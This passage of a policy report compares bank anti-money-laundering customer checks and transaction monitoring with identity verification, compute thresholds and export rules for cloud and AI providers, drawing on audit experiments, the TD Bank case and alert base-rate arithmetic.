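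They signalled risk mainly through the country of registration. Australia and New Zealand were the harmless baseline, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, Pakistan suggested terrorist financing, and the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion. Some emails also said that the owner would not disclose his identity. The emails gave a turnover of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, to test whether banks would make more effort, or take more risks, for a richer customer.

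Banks answered 22.7 per cent of the requests. They refused the Pakistani entities and the owners who insisted on secrecy more often, but the banks willing to deal with them were no more likely to ask for identification. Most of the other risk signals made little difference, and turnover made none. In a survey, 116 scholars had predicted much larger effects.

The 2021 draft calls the banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The summary published with Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for Banking Bad?* is probably fairer. It describes the banks as moderately responsive to risk, but with small effects.

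The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but did not own them, so when a bank asked for "your passport", it was unclear whose it wanted. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that these had to be the owner's. This is a serious gap because formation agents sell the services of nominees, people who lend their names as directors and may do so for hundreds of companies. Even a careful check of a nominee's passport does not show who controls the money.

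Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest in *Banking bad?* that banks respond by routine. Banks write manuals and checklists so that thousands of employees will treat customers consistently. A checklist can easily require a passport from everyone, but it is much harder to write one that helps a junior employee recognize when a consultant from Bangladesh needs closer scrutiny. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not confirm it because it did not observe what happened inside the banks. It fits a 2021 complaint by FATF's president that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "tick-box approach" and paid too little attention to the real risks. AI providers with millions of customers would have at least as much reason to rely on routines.

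### Emails are not opened accounts

The researchers followed up unclear replies, and they counted a bank as breaking the rule only if it still had not asked for the owner's identification after repeated prompts. But the banks' email replies were not binding, and even a bank that broke the rule by this measure might have insisted on identification before opening the account.

For shell companies, there is some evidence that the lax replies were sincere. *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (Sharman, 2010) describes how Sharman had earlier approached 54 firms, trying to set up companies without proving his identity and then open bank accounts for them. He writes in *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (Good Authority, 2016) that a firm in Wyoming offered him an untraceable company with a bank account, and suggested that he also pay to use an employee's Social Security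 number to obscure the trail. In 2012 a journalist from NPR, the American public radio network, set up a company in Belize and another in Delaware. The Belize firm followed the identification rule, but the Delaware firm asked no questions.

These few cases are better evidence about formation agents than about banks. The researchers testing banks planned to open several accounts and transfer money between them, which would have been a much better test, but they report only what banks offered and asked for by email. It is reasonable to conclude that banks often handle enquiries from risky companies poorly, but the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how many such companies would get an account.

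The first experiment took place in 2010 and 2011, and Findley and colleagues repeated it in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches to formation agents. Offers without any identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, but refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. The two experiments used different lists of agents, so the apparent decline in checks may not be real, but the results show no sign of the improvement that a decade of new rules should have produced. Practice may have changed again since 2021.

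### The American register

If private firms don't reliably record who owns a company, the state can try to do it. When the researchers ran their first experiment, they knew of only one government register, in Jersey, that held the names of beneficial owners. Britain and the European Union later promoted public registers but didn't require proof of what people entered, and Findley and colleagues found an entry in the British one for a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven".

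The United States adopted the idea in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The Act required companies to give FinCEN the name, date of birth, address and identity document number of anyone who controlled them or owned at least a quarter of them. FinCEN began collecting the reports in January 2024. Law enforcement agencies could apply to search the register, and the Act allowed banks to consult it with the company's consent, but it was not open to the public.

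It lasted little more than a year in that form. *Illicit Finance* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes the changes. Two district courts initially paused the reporting deadlines in December 2024 and January 2025, after companies and others challenged the Act. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all American companies. The number of companies that had to report fell by more than 99 per cent, from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Those remaining are foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, and they don't have to name American owners. FinCEN had not finalised the rule by 1 June 2026.

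Six federal agencies had access during a pilot programme. They made 836 searches in September 2024, 16 in January 2025 and 80 in March 2026. FinCEN blames the decline on the lawsuits and the changes to the programme. These may well explain why use stayed low, but searches had already dropped to 260 in October 2024, before the courts intervened. The FBI and two other agencies have since left the pilot.

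None of this shows that a register cannot work, because only a few agencies used this one, for a few months, before it lost nearly all the companies it was meant to cover. GAO examined who had access and how FinCEN protected the data, so its audit doesn't show how useful the searches were or how many of the reports were true. FinCEN still holds about 16.4 million reports, including some 15,000 from foreign companies, and has not decided what to do with the ones the law no longer requires.

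In February 2026 FinCEN also relaxed the duty on banks, which no longer have to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opens a new account. Even a full register would have been of little direct use to an AI provider, because the Act gave access only to government bodies and financial institutions. A provider that wanted to know who owned or controlled a corporate customer would have to ask the customer, as the banks did.

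### Forged documents and faces

In the experiments, a firm counted as compliant if it asked for the right document. Nobody sent the firms a document, so the results don't show how many would have noticed a forgery.

This matters more now that a customer can open an account without meeting anyone. A typical remote check asks for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video, and software compares the faces. An image model can help to forge the document, and a face-swapping tool can put the matching face into the video. In a 2024 alert, FinCEN warned banks about the use of AI-generated media in identity fraud. TRM Labs found that by 2026 criminals could buy the tools ready-made. A copy of a passport is therefore weaker evidence than it was when Findley and his co-authors wrote their first emails.

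A firm can demand stronger proof. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed, and an image model cannot forge that signature. But some honest customers don't have a suitable document or a phone that can read it, and a criminal who can't forge a document can pay someone else to use a real one.

Identity checks also go out of date. In *Business identity checks face limits*, Liang (2026) uses a sanctions-evasion case and new British prosecutions over company directors' identities to show the weakness of checking a business only once, since its ownership and risks can change afterwards. For example, a fraudster may take over an honest company months after it passes every check.

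### A real person with unknown plans

Even a perfect identity check establishes only that the customer exists and is the person in the passport. A money mule can pass it, because the mule is a real person opening an account in their own name. So can the trafficker with the restaurant, who has a valid passport and a working business. A worker held captive in a scam compound would also pass, and the firm would record the victim's name instead of the boss's.

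Banks also ask customers what they want the account for, but a criminal can give the same answer as anyone else, and the bank has no account activity yet to check it against. A verified name helps investigators, makes it harder for a banned customer to return, and may deter people who fear being traced. Some AI providers have introduced identity checks, which can offer the same benefits but cannot reveal what a new customer is planning.

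In the shell-company experiment, only the customer's email gave clues to what he wanted the company for, and his passport would not have shown it. The email from the procurement consultant from Uzbekistan showed an obvious corruption risk, but agents who answered such emails were about as likely to ask for a certified passport as those who answered the consultant from Norway.

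## Customer checks for cloud computing and AI services

A company that rents out computing power can measure how much each customer uses. Egan and Heim based a 2023 proposal on that figure. They wanted the US government to make cloud providers identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable and potentially dangerous AI models. They took the design from banking, although they were worried about foreign armies and public safety rather than financial crime.

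### A threshold for the largest customers

The threshold would be a total number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of models would have reached it. Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert the hours into calculations without looking at the customer's data or code. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give providers time to finish the checks before a customer crossed it. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier developer or about as much, and orders that large usually go through a sales team.

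Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and a list of directors, along with the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. It would check these against government registers and ask how the customer planned to use the computing power. It would then watch for usage that didn't fit that plan, such as a customer who had planned to run a finished model but appeared to be training a new one.

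The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would have to report customers that matched them. A customer might match if it was on a US sanctions or export blacklist, if nobody could tell where its money came from, or if it wanted far more computing power than the leading models required. The government could also order a provider to pause or end a customer's access.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reporting rose sharply. Egan and Heim therefore advised regulators to show early that they would impose serious penalties. Bank customers had also learned to split cash deposits to stay under the reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly split a project between several cloud providers. The providers would need to share information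 to notice, and competition law might restrict that.

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost little because it would affect few customers. For comparison, they cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They also hoped the new federal register of beneficial owners would help against shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it.

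### From cloud accounts to chip exports

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for cloud customers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's in that it had no threshold and covered even free trials, but it was narrower in that it would have required providers to verify only foreign customers.

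To find out which customers were foreign, providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses. They would then have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and any foreign beneficial owners, using methods they chose themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not include national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models capable of assisting cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department could have restricted accounts from countries or people with a record of abuse.

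When the department consulted companies and others in 2021, some said that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. Others feared that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, objected that the later proposal's definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope, and that the proposal ignored how little some firms can find out about the people who use their services.

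The proposal might have helped against fraud. A fraudster may rent a server to run an open-weight model without an AI provider monitoring him, and a foreign fraudster renting from an American company would have had to prove his identity. But the rule applied to services on which customers run software of their choice, so it probably would not have covered a chatbot.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule was based on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for the duties concerning foreign resellers.

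In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export-control rule that requires recipients of certain AI chips to screen the people who will use them remotely. An exporter applying for a licence must also list any remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

A broader rule followed in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. Before the rule, companies could do this legally. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

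Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power, which is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

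The rule controls exports, but in practice it makes data centre operators check their customers, because they cannot tell whether the rule applies without knowing who ultimately owns a large customer. Like Egan and Heim's plan, it concerns a small number of companies that each use a lot of hardware.

### A scammer needs very little computing power

Egan and Heim did not expect their scheme to catch every dangerous use of AI. They noted that some harmful models need little computing power to train, and argued that a threshold low enough to include all models would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They also left out the computing power used to run finished models, which is all a fraudster or launderer needs.

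At the rate in Squire's marketplace experiment, obtaining 10,000 payments would cost $250. No spending threshold could distinguish a swindler spending that much from a student or a small shop.

Scammers can also split up their work much more easily than developers training frontier models can. A developer wants thousands of connected chips and loses efficiency by spreading them across several providers. A scammer's messages don't depend on one another, so he can send them through a hundred accounts with no loss except the time it takes to open the accounts.

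Even heavy use of an AI service is weak evidence of fraud. A large bill for chips suggests that someone is training a large model, which is what Egan and Heim wanted to know. But a large number of messages could come from a scam centre or a travel agency's customer service.

A cloud provider with fifty customers above a threshold can assign someone to study each one, call its directors and follow up on odd answers. An AI provider with tens of millions of users would have to automate the checks, and nearly all of those users would be honest.

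### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

AI providers have so far avoided checking every customer. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that use its programming interface. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted "to mitigate unsafe use of AI" after a small minority of developers had deliberately misused the interface. Someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued identity document, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Verified organisations got access to advanced models and additional features. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and warned that it could create a false sense of security.

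OpenAI has since expanded the check. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a customer may now have to verify a business, a person or both, depending on the product. Advertisers need only the business check, for which OpenAI may ask for the legal name, address, registration number and intended use, and compare them with official records. For the identity check, it asks for a photograph of a physical document and sometimes a selfie. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and can't verify another after 90 days. Passing does not guarantee access, because some products and programmes require a separate review. A customer who fails can keep using what they already had.

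Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Users need a physical identity document and a phone that can take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

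Anthropic can also require users to prove their identity if its systems detect signs that an account is being resold or used from a country Anthropic does not serve, and it bans those who fail.

| Check | What triggers it | What passing allows | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI business or identity check | Wanting certain products, models or programmes | Use of them, sometimes after further review | Existing access continues |
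| Anthropic check for a capability | Trying to use certain capabilities | Use of those capabilities | The user can try again or ask for help |
| Anthropic check on suspicion | Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country | Keeping the account | Ban |
| Trusted access | Needing high-risk biology or hacking capabilities | Capabilities withheld from the public | Use of models with tighter limits |

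None of these checks is aimed at money laundering, and most known scam-centre uses would not trigger them. For example, a scammer who translates romantic messages on an ordinary account doesn't need an advanced feature and isn't reselling anything. The suspicion check could still catch some scammers because it covers users who hide their location, as scam-centre workers often do.

### Trusted access for biologists and security teams

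Trusted-access programmes reserve certain capabilities for people whose identity, employer and purpose the provider has reviewed. The case for them is strongest in biology, where the same request can help make a vaccine or a weapon. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins in state-supported projects. Anthropic's automated filter let most of the work through because it was built to stop novices from making known weapons, not to screen new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, and says other AI companies have taken similar steps.

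Security work has the same difficulty, since a team protecting a company's software looks for the same flaws as an attacker. Anthropic does not make its most capable hacking models, in the Mythos series, available to the general public. In April 2026, it gave the first Mythos model to selected organisations to use in securing their own software.

An identity check alone would have found little wrong in the biology cases, because the users were working scientists. Anthropic became concerned about one project partly because it was to take place at a military research institute. A trusted-access programme therefore has to check the user's institution and work as well as their identity, and keep enough data to detect changes in the work.

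These checks take a lot of effort for each user, but relatively few people apply, most have a laboratory or employer that can vouch for them, and the capability is valuable enough to justify some paperwork. People with everyday requests, such as help with a friendly message in Portuguese, have nobody who can vouch for them in the same way.

### Resellers and borrowed accounts

Any of these checks can fail if the person who passes it is not the person who uses the model. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but resellers sell access there. They open accounts in countries that Anthropic does serve, send their customers' requests through those accounts and pass back the answers. Anthropic found that such services create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use stolen keys, the codes that let software use a paying customer's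 account.

One Chinese technology company used Claude through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In a separate case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic also banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

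Anthropic is partly describing its competitors here, and outsiders can't check its claims about which company was behind each network. But it is well placed to count the accounts it closed and to notice when an operator returns.

Banks face this problem in correspondent banking, where one bank provides accounts and payments for another. Suppose a bank in a small country keeps a dollar account with a bank in New York so that its customers can send dollars abroad. The New York bank handles their payments without having checked the customers itself. If the small bank then lets a third bank use the account, the third bank's customers are one step further removed from the New York bank. Bankers call this a nested account, and it lets a launderer send money through the New York bank by using whichever bank in the chain has the weakest checks.

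FATF's standards do not require the New York bank to identify every one of these people. Before opening the account, it must understand the foreign bank's business and reputation, assess that bank's controls against laundering and get approval from its own senior management. If the foreign bank's customers can use the account directly, the New York bank must be satisfied that the foreign bank has identified them and can provide their details on request. For certain higher-risk foreign banks, American rules also require it to find out whether other banks use the account and, where appropriate, which ones.

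An AI provider could treat companies that openly build apps on its models in much the same way. It could ask how they identify their users, require them to investigate abuse it reports, and forbid them to pass access on without permission. The 2024 cloud proposal contained a version of this. American resellers would have had to run their own identity checks or adopt their provider's, and providers would have had to require foreign resellers to run checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security included these duties because resellers that didn't record their customers' identities had made it harder for investigators to identify hackers.

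The comparison is weaker for secret resellers. A foreign bank normally has a licence, a supervisor and a reputation to protect, and losing its dollar account could ruin it. A secret reseller has none of these and can replace a closed account cheaply. It is closer to a customer who runs an unlicensed money-transfer business through a personal bank account. Banks have to find such customers by their behaviour, and Anthropic does much the same when it looks for accounts that share technical traces and tries to attribute them to one organisation.

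Identity checks can at least make hidden resale more expensive. If each person may verify only one account, as at OpenAI, a pool of 5,000 verified accounts needs 5,000 identities. TRM Labs found a vendor charging $500 for a fake face, and at that price the pool would cost $2.5 million. A reseller could probably pay real people much less to verify the accounts. It could also avoid the check by using stolen keys, which belong to customers who have already passed it. Anthropic describes a hacking case in which a criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks.

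Business checks can also miss who owns a customer. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax ran its own resale service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The shell company could have passed a check of its name and registration number. A provider would need to know the beneficial owners to recognise a company like this, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published list of requirements mentions beneficial owners.

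### Privacy, breaches and missing documents

Ordinary users bear most of the burden of these checks. An identity check can turn an account under a nickname into a record of what a named person has asked about their health, marriage or debts. This changes less for a subscriber who already pays with a card in their own name than for someone who uses a free account under an invented name.

Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic says that it looks at them only when needed, for example to review an appeal, and does not use them to train models. But it will disclose verification data if a valid legal demand requires it. An investigator who also obtained the conversations could then link them to a name. That can help solve a fraud, but it may also deter people from asking a model about an abusive partner or an illegal drug. Users of both companies complained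 when the checks were introduced. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user objected to handing over identity papers and facial data merely to use newer models.

Stored documents can also be stolen. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes hackers linked to Russia who took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Another group took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology provider. OpenAI has also used Persona, so one breach there could expose customers of both companies. People can change a stolen password, but not their face or date of birth, and criminals can use stolen identity records to pass another company's check. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting the images once it has confirmed a customer's identity. Banks generally can't, because AML laws require them to keep identification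 records for years after a customer leaves. A provider brought under those laws would probably have to do the same.

Some honest people cannot pass these identity checks. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list, and both companies reject expired documents, photocopies and digital identity cards. A refugee whose passport has expired would fail, as would someone whose only current identity card is on their phone. Refusing digital cards may not improve security, because some carry the same kind of state signature as a passport chip. OpenAI does not explain individual decisions or let its staff override them, so someone wrongly rejected may not find out why.

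People who fail the checks, or live where a service isn't available, can still buy access from a reseller. Anthropic found that some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers, which may be worse for customers' privacy than any identity check. If a provider demanded a passport from everyone, more people would buy from these resellers.

### Which services should ask for a passport

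Checks are easiest to justify for companies that rent large numbers of AI chips. These companies are few, they already have registration papers and owners on record, and checking them does not expose anyone's conversations. Trusted access to dangerous biological and hacking capabilities also justifies a thorough check, since a single misuse could do great harm.

For financial crime, customer checks are best suited to business accounts that serve other people or send very large numbers of requests. A provider should know who owns such a business, what it does and how it deals with abuse by its users. These checks would make it harder to run a large fraud through a shell company and would give investigators somewhere to start, but they would not stop a determined reseller. A small developer testing an idea could begin without a check and complete one when usage reached a set level. This threshold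 could limit how many businesses need a check, though it would not identify fraudsters.

AI providers should not require a passport for ordinary chat accounts by default. Asking for one is more justified when a provider sees specific signs that a user is reselling access or returning after a ban, provided that honest users have another way to show they are legitimate. Many scammers would keep their accounts under this policy, including workers in scam compounds who use ChatGPT one conversation at a time. Checking every user would catch some of them, but it would require collecting identity documents from millions of people.

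## TD Bank and the monitoring of transactions

A criminal who has passed the identity check, or paid someone else to pass it, still has to use the account. A bank with millions of customers uses software for the first review of their payments.

### From a warning sign to an alert

Some customers split their cash into smaller deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, an illegal practice known as structuring. To write a rule that detects structuring, a bank has to choose a pattern, a threshold, a time window and a group of customers. Each bank chooses its own figures. For example, a bank might look for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 that add up to more than $25,000 within ten days in a personal account. The software then produces an alert for every account that fits.

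The choice of customer group matters too. If the trafficker's restaurant banks its $60,000 a week in seven deposits of about $8,600, its deposits look like those of an honest restaurant that banks its takings every morning. A better rule for restaurants would therefore compare the total with what the owner told the bank to expect.

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) reports that banks base their monitoring rules on "industry lore" and an assessment of their own risks. Police and financial intelligence units rarely tell banks which patterns lead to criminals, and one specialist told Redhead that choosing the settings felt like "a shot in the dark". Most systems process payments in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so the money has often moved on before anyone sees the alert.

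At the largest banks, junior staff review each alert first and close the obvious false positives, meaning legitimate customers or actions that were flagged. A second team checks whether the remaining alerts give real grounds for concern. Experienced investigators then examine the hardest cases and recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). An American bank must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them.

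A small change in a threshold can add or remove a lot of work. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both legal reporting thresholds, to $20,000 for cash and $10,000 for suspicious activity, would have reduced the number of cash reports banks filed in 2018 by 65 per cent and the number of SARs by 21 per cent. Banks can check their own thresholds by examining a sample of activity just below the line. If much of it should have been reported, the threshold is too high.

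### What TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and a subsidiary of a Canadian group, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act. It admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds details that the bank neither admitted nor denied.

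From about 2011, TD Bank's software did not check most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, or any domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and regular bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92 per cent of its transactions by number and 74 per cent by value. The Department of Justice describes these as a mix of lower and higher risks. Most were presumably ordinary business, but the bank had no systematic way to find the exceptions.

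Some of TD Bank's monitoring rules could hardly ever produce an alert. In 2017 the bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two rules written for wire transfers, which looked for more than $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out within five days. But Zelle customers could move at most $10,000 in 30 days. The bank nevertheless told a regulator that it was monitoring Zelle, and customers sent more than $75 billion through the service with almost no effective checks.

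TD Bank applied the same dollar thresholds to a sole trader as to a Fortune 500 company. In 2011 it switched off several rules on large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust and reinstate them, but left them off until late 2022. From 2014 to 2022 it added no rules and removed at least nine.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who deposited cash, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, in accounts under other people's names. The bank's staff processed about $470 million for this network and accepted more than $57,000 in gift cards from Sze. A second network posed as jewellery businesses and moved nearly $120 million before the bank reported it. Others deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. They moved about $39 million of this through accounts that five bank employees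 had opened for them.

Better rules would have helped, but people at the bank had already noticed Sze. One branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Branch staff sent repeated warnings to the anti-money-laundering team. According to FinCEN, a manager there told them not to report the same customers again for six months because an investigation was already under way, and some staff took this to mean that the activity was acceptable. The bank filed SARs, many of them late, on more than 70 per cent of the network's transactions, but only six named Sze as a subject.

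The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) puts the criminal fine and forfeiture at almost $1.89 billion. FinCEN imposed a further $1.3 billion penalty, its largest ever against a bank, and four years of independent monitoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank $450 million and limited its growth, as PYMNTS's *Regulators Tell TD Bank How to Fix AML Failures* reports. Because the agencies credited some payments against one another, the total was $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

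### Why a bank would want fewer alerts

Producing an alert costs almost nothing, but someone has to review it. One software specialist told Redhead that handling an alert typically accounts for more than 90 per cent of its cost. TD Bank's executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent.

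With a fixed number of reviewers, every new rule lengthened the queue of alerts. FinCEN found that the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018, and the bank filed over 6,000 SARs late during periods of backlog. When staff proposed updating the list of high-risk countries in the rules for monitoring cash withdrawals, they calculated that adding all such countries would increase monthly alerts from those rules by more than 250 per cent. The bank approved only changes to its high-risk-country rules that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Another internal message called new rules "regrettable spend" unless the bank absolutely needed them.

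Regulators can also spot a backlog more easily than a missing rule. An examiner can count unreviewed alerts, but a payment that never triggered an alert looks like any other payment. A poorly monitored bank can therefore appear to be in better order than one that is struggling to review its alerts. Regulators and auditors did notice weaknesses at TD Bank and raised them repeatedly from 2013, but more than a decade passed before the guilty plea.

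A bank that identifies a launderer can also lose a profitable customer. TD Bank's sales staff acknowledged that large cash deposits made their relationship with one group of supposed precious-metals dealers "so lucrative". Even after employees asked to close suspicious accounts, the bank took so long to close them that the account holders received more than $5 billion in the meantime.

The bank pays for the reviewers and loses the customer's fees, while most of the benefit goes to the public. An AI provider that reviews suspicious conversations would be in much the same position. Penalties are meant to correct this, but a $3.1 billion penalty can deter other banks only if they think they will be caught. Regulators should also ask what a monitoring system leaves out, because a short queue of alerts may mean that the software checks very little.

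### Sixteen million alerts

Fear of punishment can push banks towards the opposite failure. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks in 2018 about their work in 2017. They employed more than 14,000 people on Bank Secrecy Act compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. Some of the banks also recorded how often police and other investigators followed up on a report with questions. The median was 4 per cent of reports, and the table applies that figure to all 19 banks.

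| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million | 100% |
| SARs filed | about 640,000 | 4% |
| SARs followed up (estimate) | about 25,600 | 0.16% |

On these figures, staff reviewed about 625 alerts for each report that led to a further inquiry. The percentages are approximate because some reports begin with a tip from branch staff instead of an alert, and one report may combine several alerts. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank, so the last figure understates the value of the reports.

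The institute represents banks and considered the rules outdated, so it had an interest in showing that effort was wasted. The survey is also too old to show how banks work in 2026. But it is unusual in counting both alerts and reports across many large banks, and the proportion it found is similar to other estimates. Most of the people Redhead interviewed said that between 2 and 10 per cent of alerts led to a report.

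Redhead's interviewees put the figure for warnings from front-office staff at 50 to 60 per cent. Employees know something about the customer and can rule out an innocent explanation before reporting. But they see only a small part of a bank's business and would never meet a customer who does everything by phone.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Companies that sell monitoring software often say that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts are false. Furst credits the figure to the consultancy PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software company's website. Microsoft gives a higher range, 95 to 98 per cent, in a blog post about banks' "antiquated" technology.

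Redhead collected the published estimates and found four main sources, all consultancies: PwC in 2010, EY and Bain in 2018, and McKinsey in 2020. Their estimates and the interviews gave a range of roughly 70 to 95 per cent, so the popular figure comes from the top end. The proportion varies by type of business. In EY's survey, 14 per cent of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 5 per cent in corporate banking and 0.2 per cent in capital markets.

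All these estimates depend on what the banks' own staff decided. An alert counts as false if a reviewer closed it, and the bank seldom learns whether the reviewer was right. One investigator told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card", and laundering has no victim at the bank to report it. With card fraud, by contrast, the customer usually calls to complain about a payment they did not make.

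Bank staff can mistake a real case for a false positive. FinCEN found that TD Bank staff closed alerts about the supposed precious-metals dealers if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed that two firms in the same trade had an innocent reason to deal with each other. Banks also file SARs on some people who have done nothing wrong, because a SAR records a suspicion.

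Banks close the great majority of their alerts without reporting anyone. The 95 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the closed alerts involved innocent activity, and it leaves out launderers who never triggered an alert.

### The arithmetic of rare crimes

Even a good rule will produce mostly false alerts if the crime is rare enough. The base rate is the share of all customers who are in fact criminal. The detection rate is the share of criminals that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent customers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are in fact criminal, and follows from the other three:

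precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

A hypothetical bank has a million customers, 1,000 of whom are launderers. Its software flags 80 per cent of the launderers and only 2 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 800 launderers and 19,980 innocent customers, so its precision (the share of flagged customers who are launderers) is only 3.8 per cent.

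Banks often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 96 per cent in this example. That figure is useful to investigators, who want to know how likely a flagged customer is to be guilty. Innocent customers would want the 2 per cent figure, since it is their chance of being flagged.

The next table changes the example in several ways. All the numbers are invented, since no bank knows its true base rate.

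| Situation | Base rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Software flags every launderer | 0.1% | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Software flags a tenth as many innocent customers | 0.1% | 80% | 0.2% | 28.6% |
| Bank monitors a group with ten times as many launderers | 1% | 80% | 2% | 28.8% |
| Bank raises its thresholds sharply | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | 16.7% |

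Catching the remaining launderers barely improves precision, because innocent customers so greatly outnumber them. Flagging fewer innocent customers helps much more. Concentrating on a riskier group also helps much more, if the bank can identify one, and this is the statistical case for the risk-based approach. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, banks had labelled about 2.36 million customers high-risk, but filed SARs on a median of only about 6 per cent of them.

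The last row shows why precision is a poor target on its own. The bank's alerts are now four times as likely to be right, but it misses 800 launderers instead of 200. TD Bank made a similar mistake. According to FinCEN, it at first adjusted its rules mainly to raise the share of alerts that led to reports, and gave little attention to what the rules missed. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules. An AI provider looking for a few fraudsters among millions of honest users would face the same trade-off.

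### What machine learning has changed

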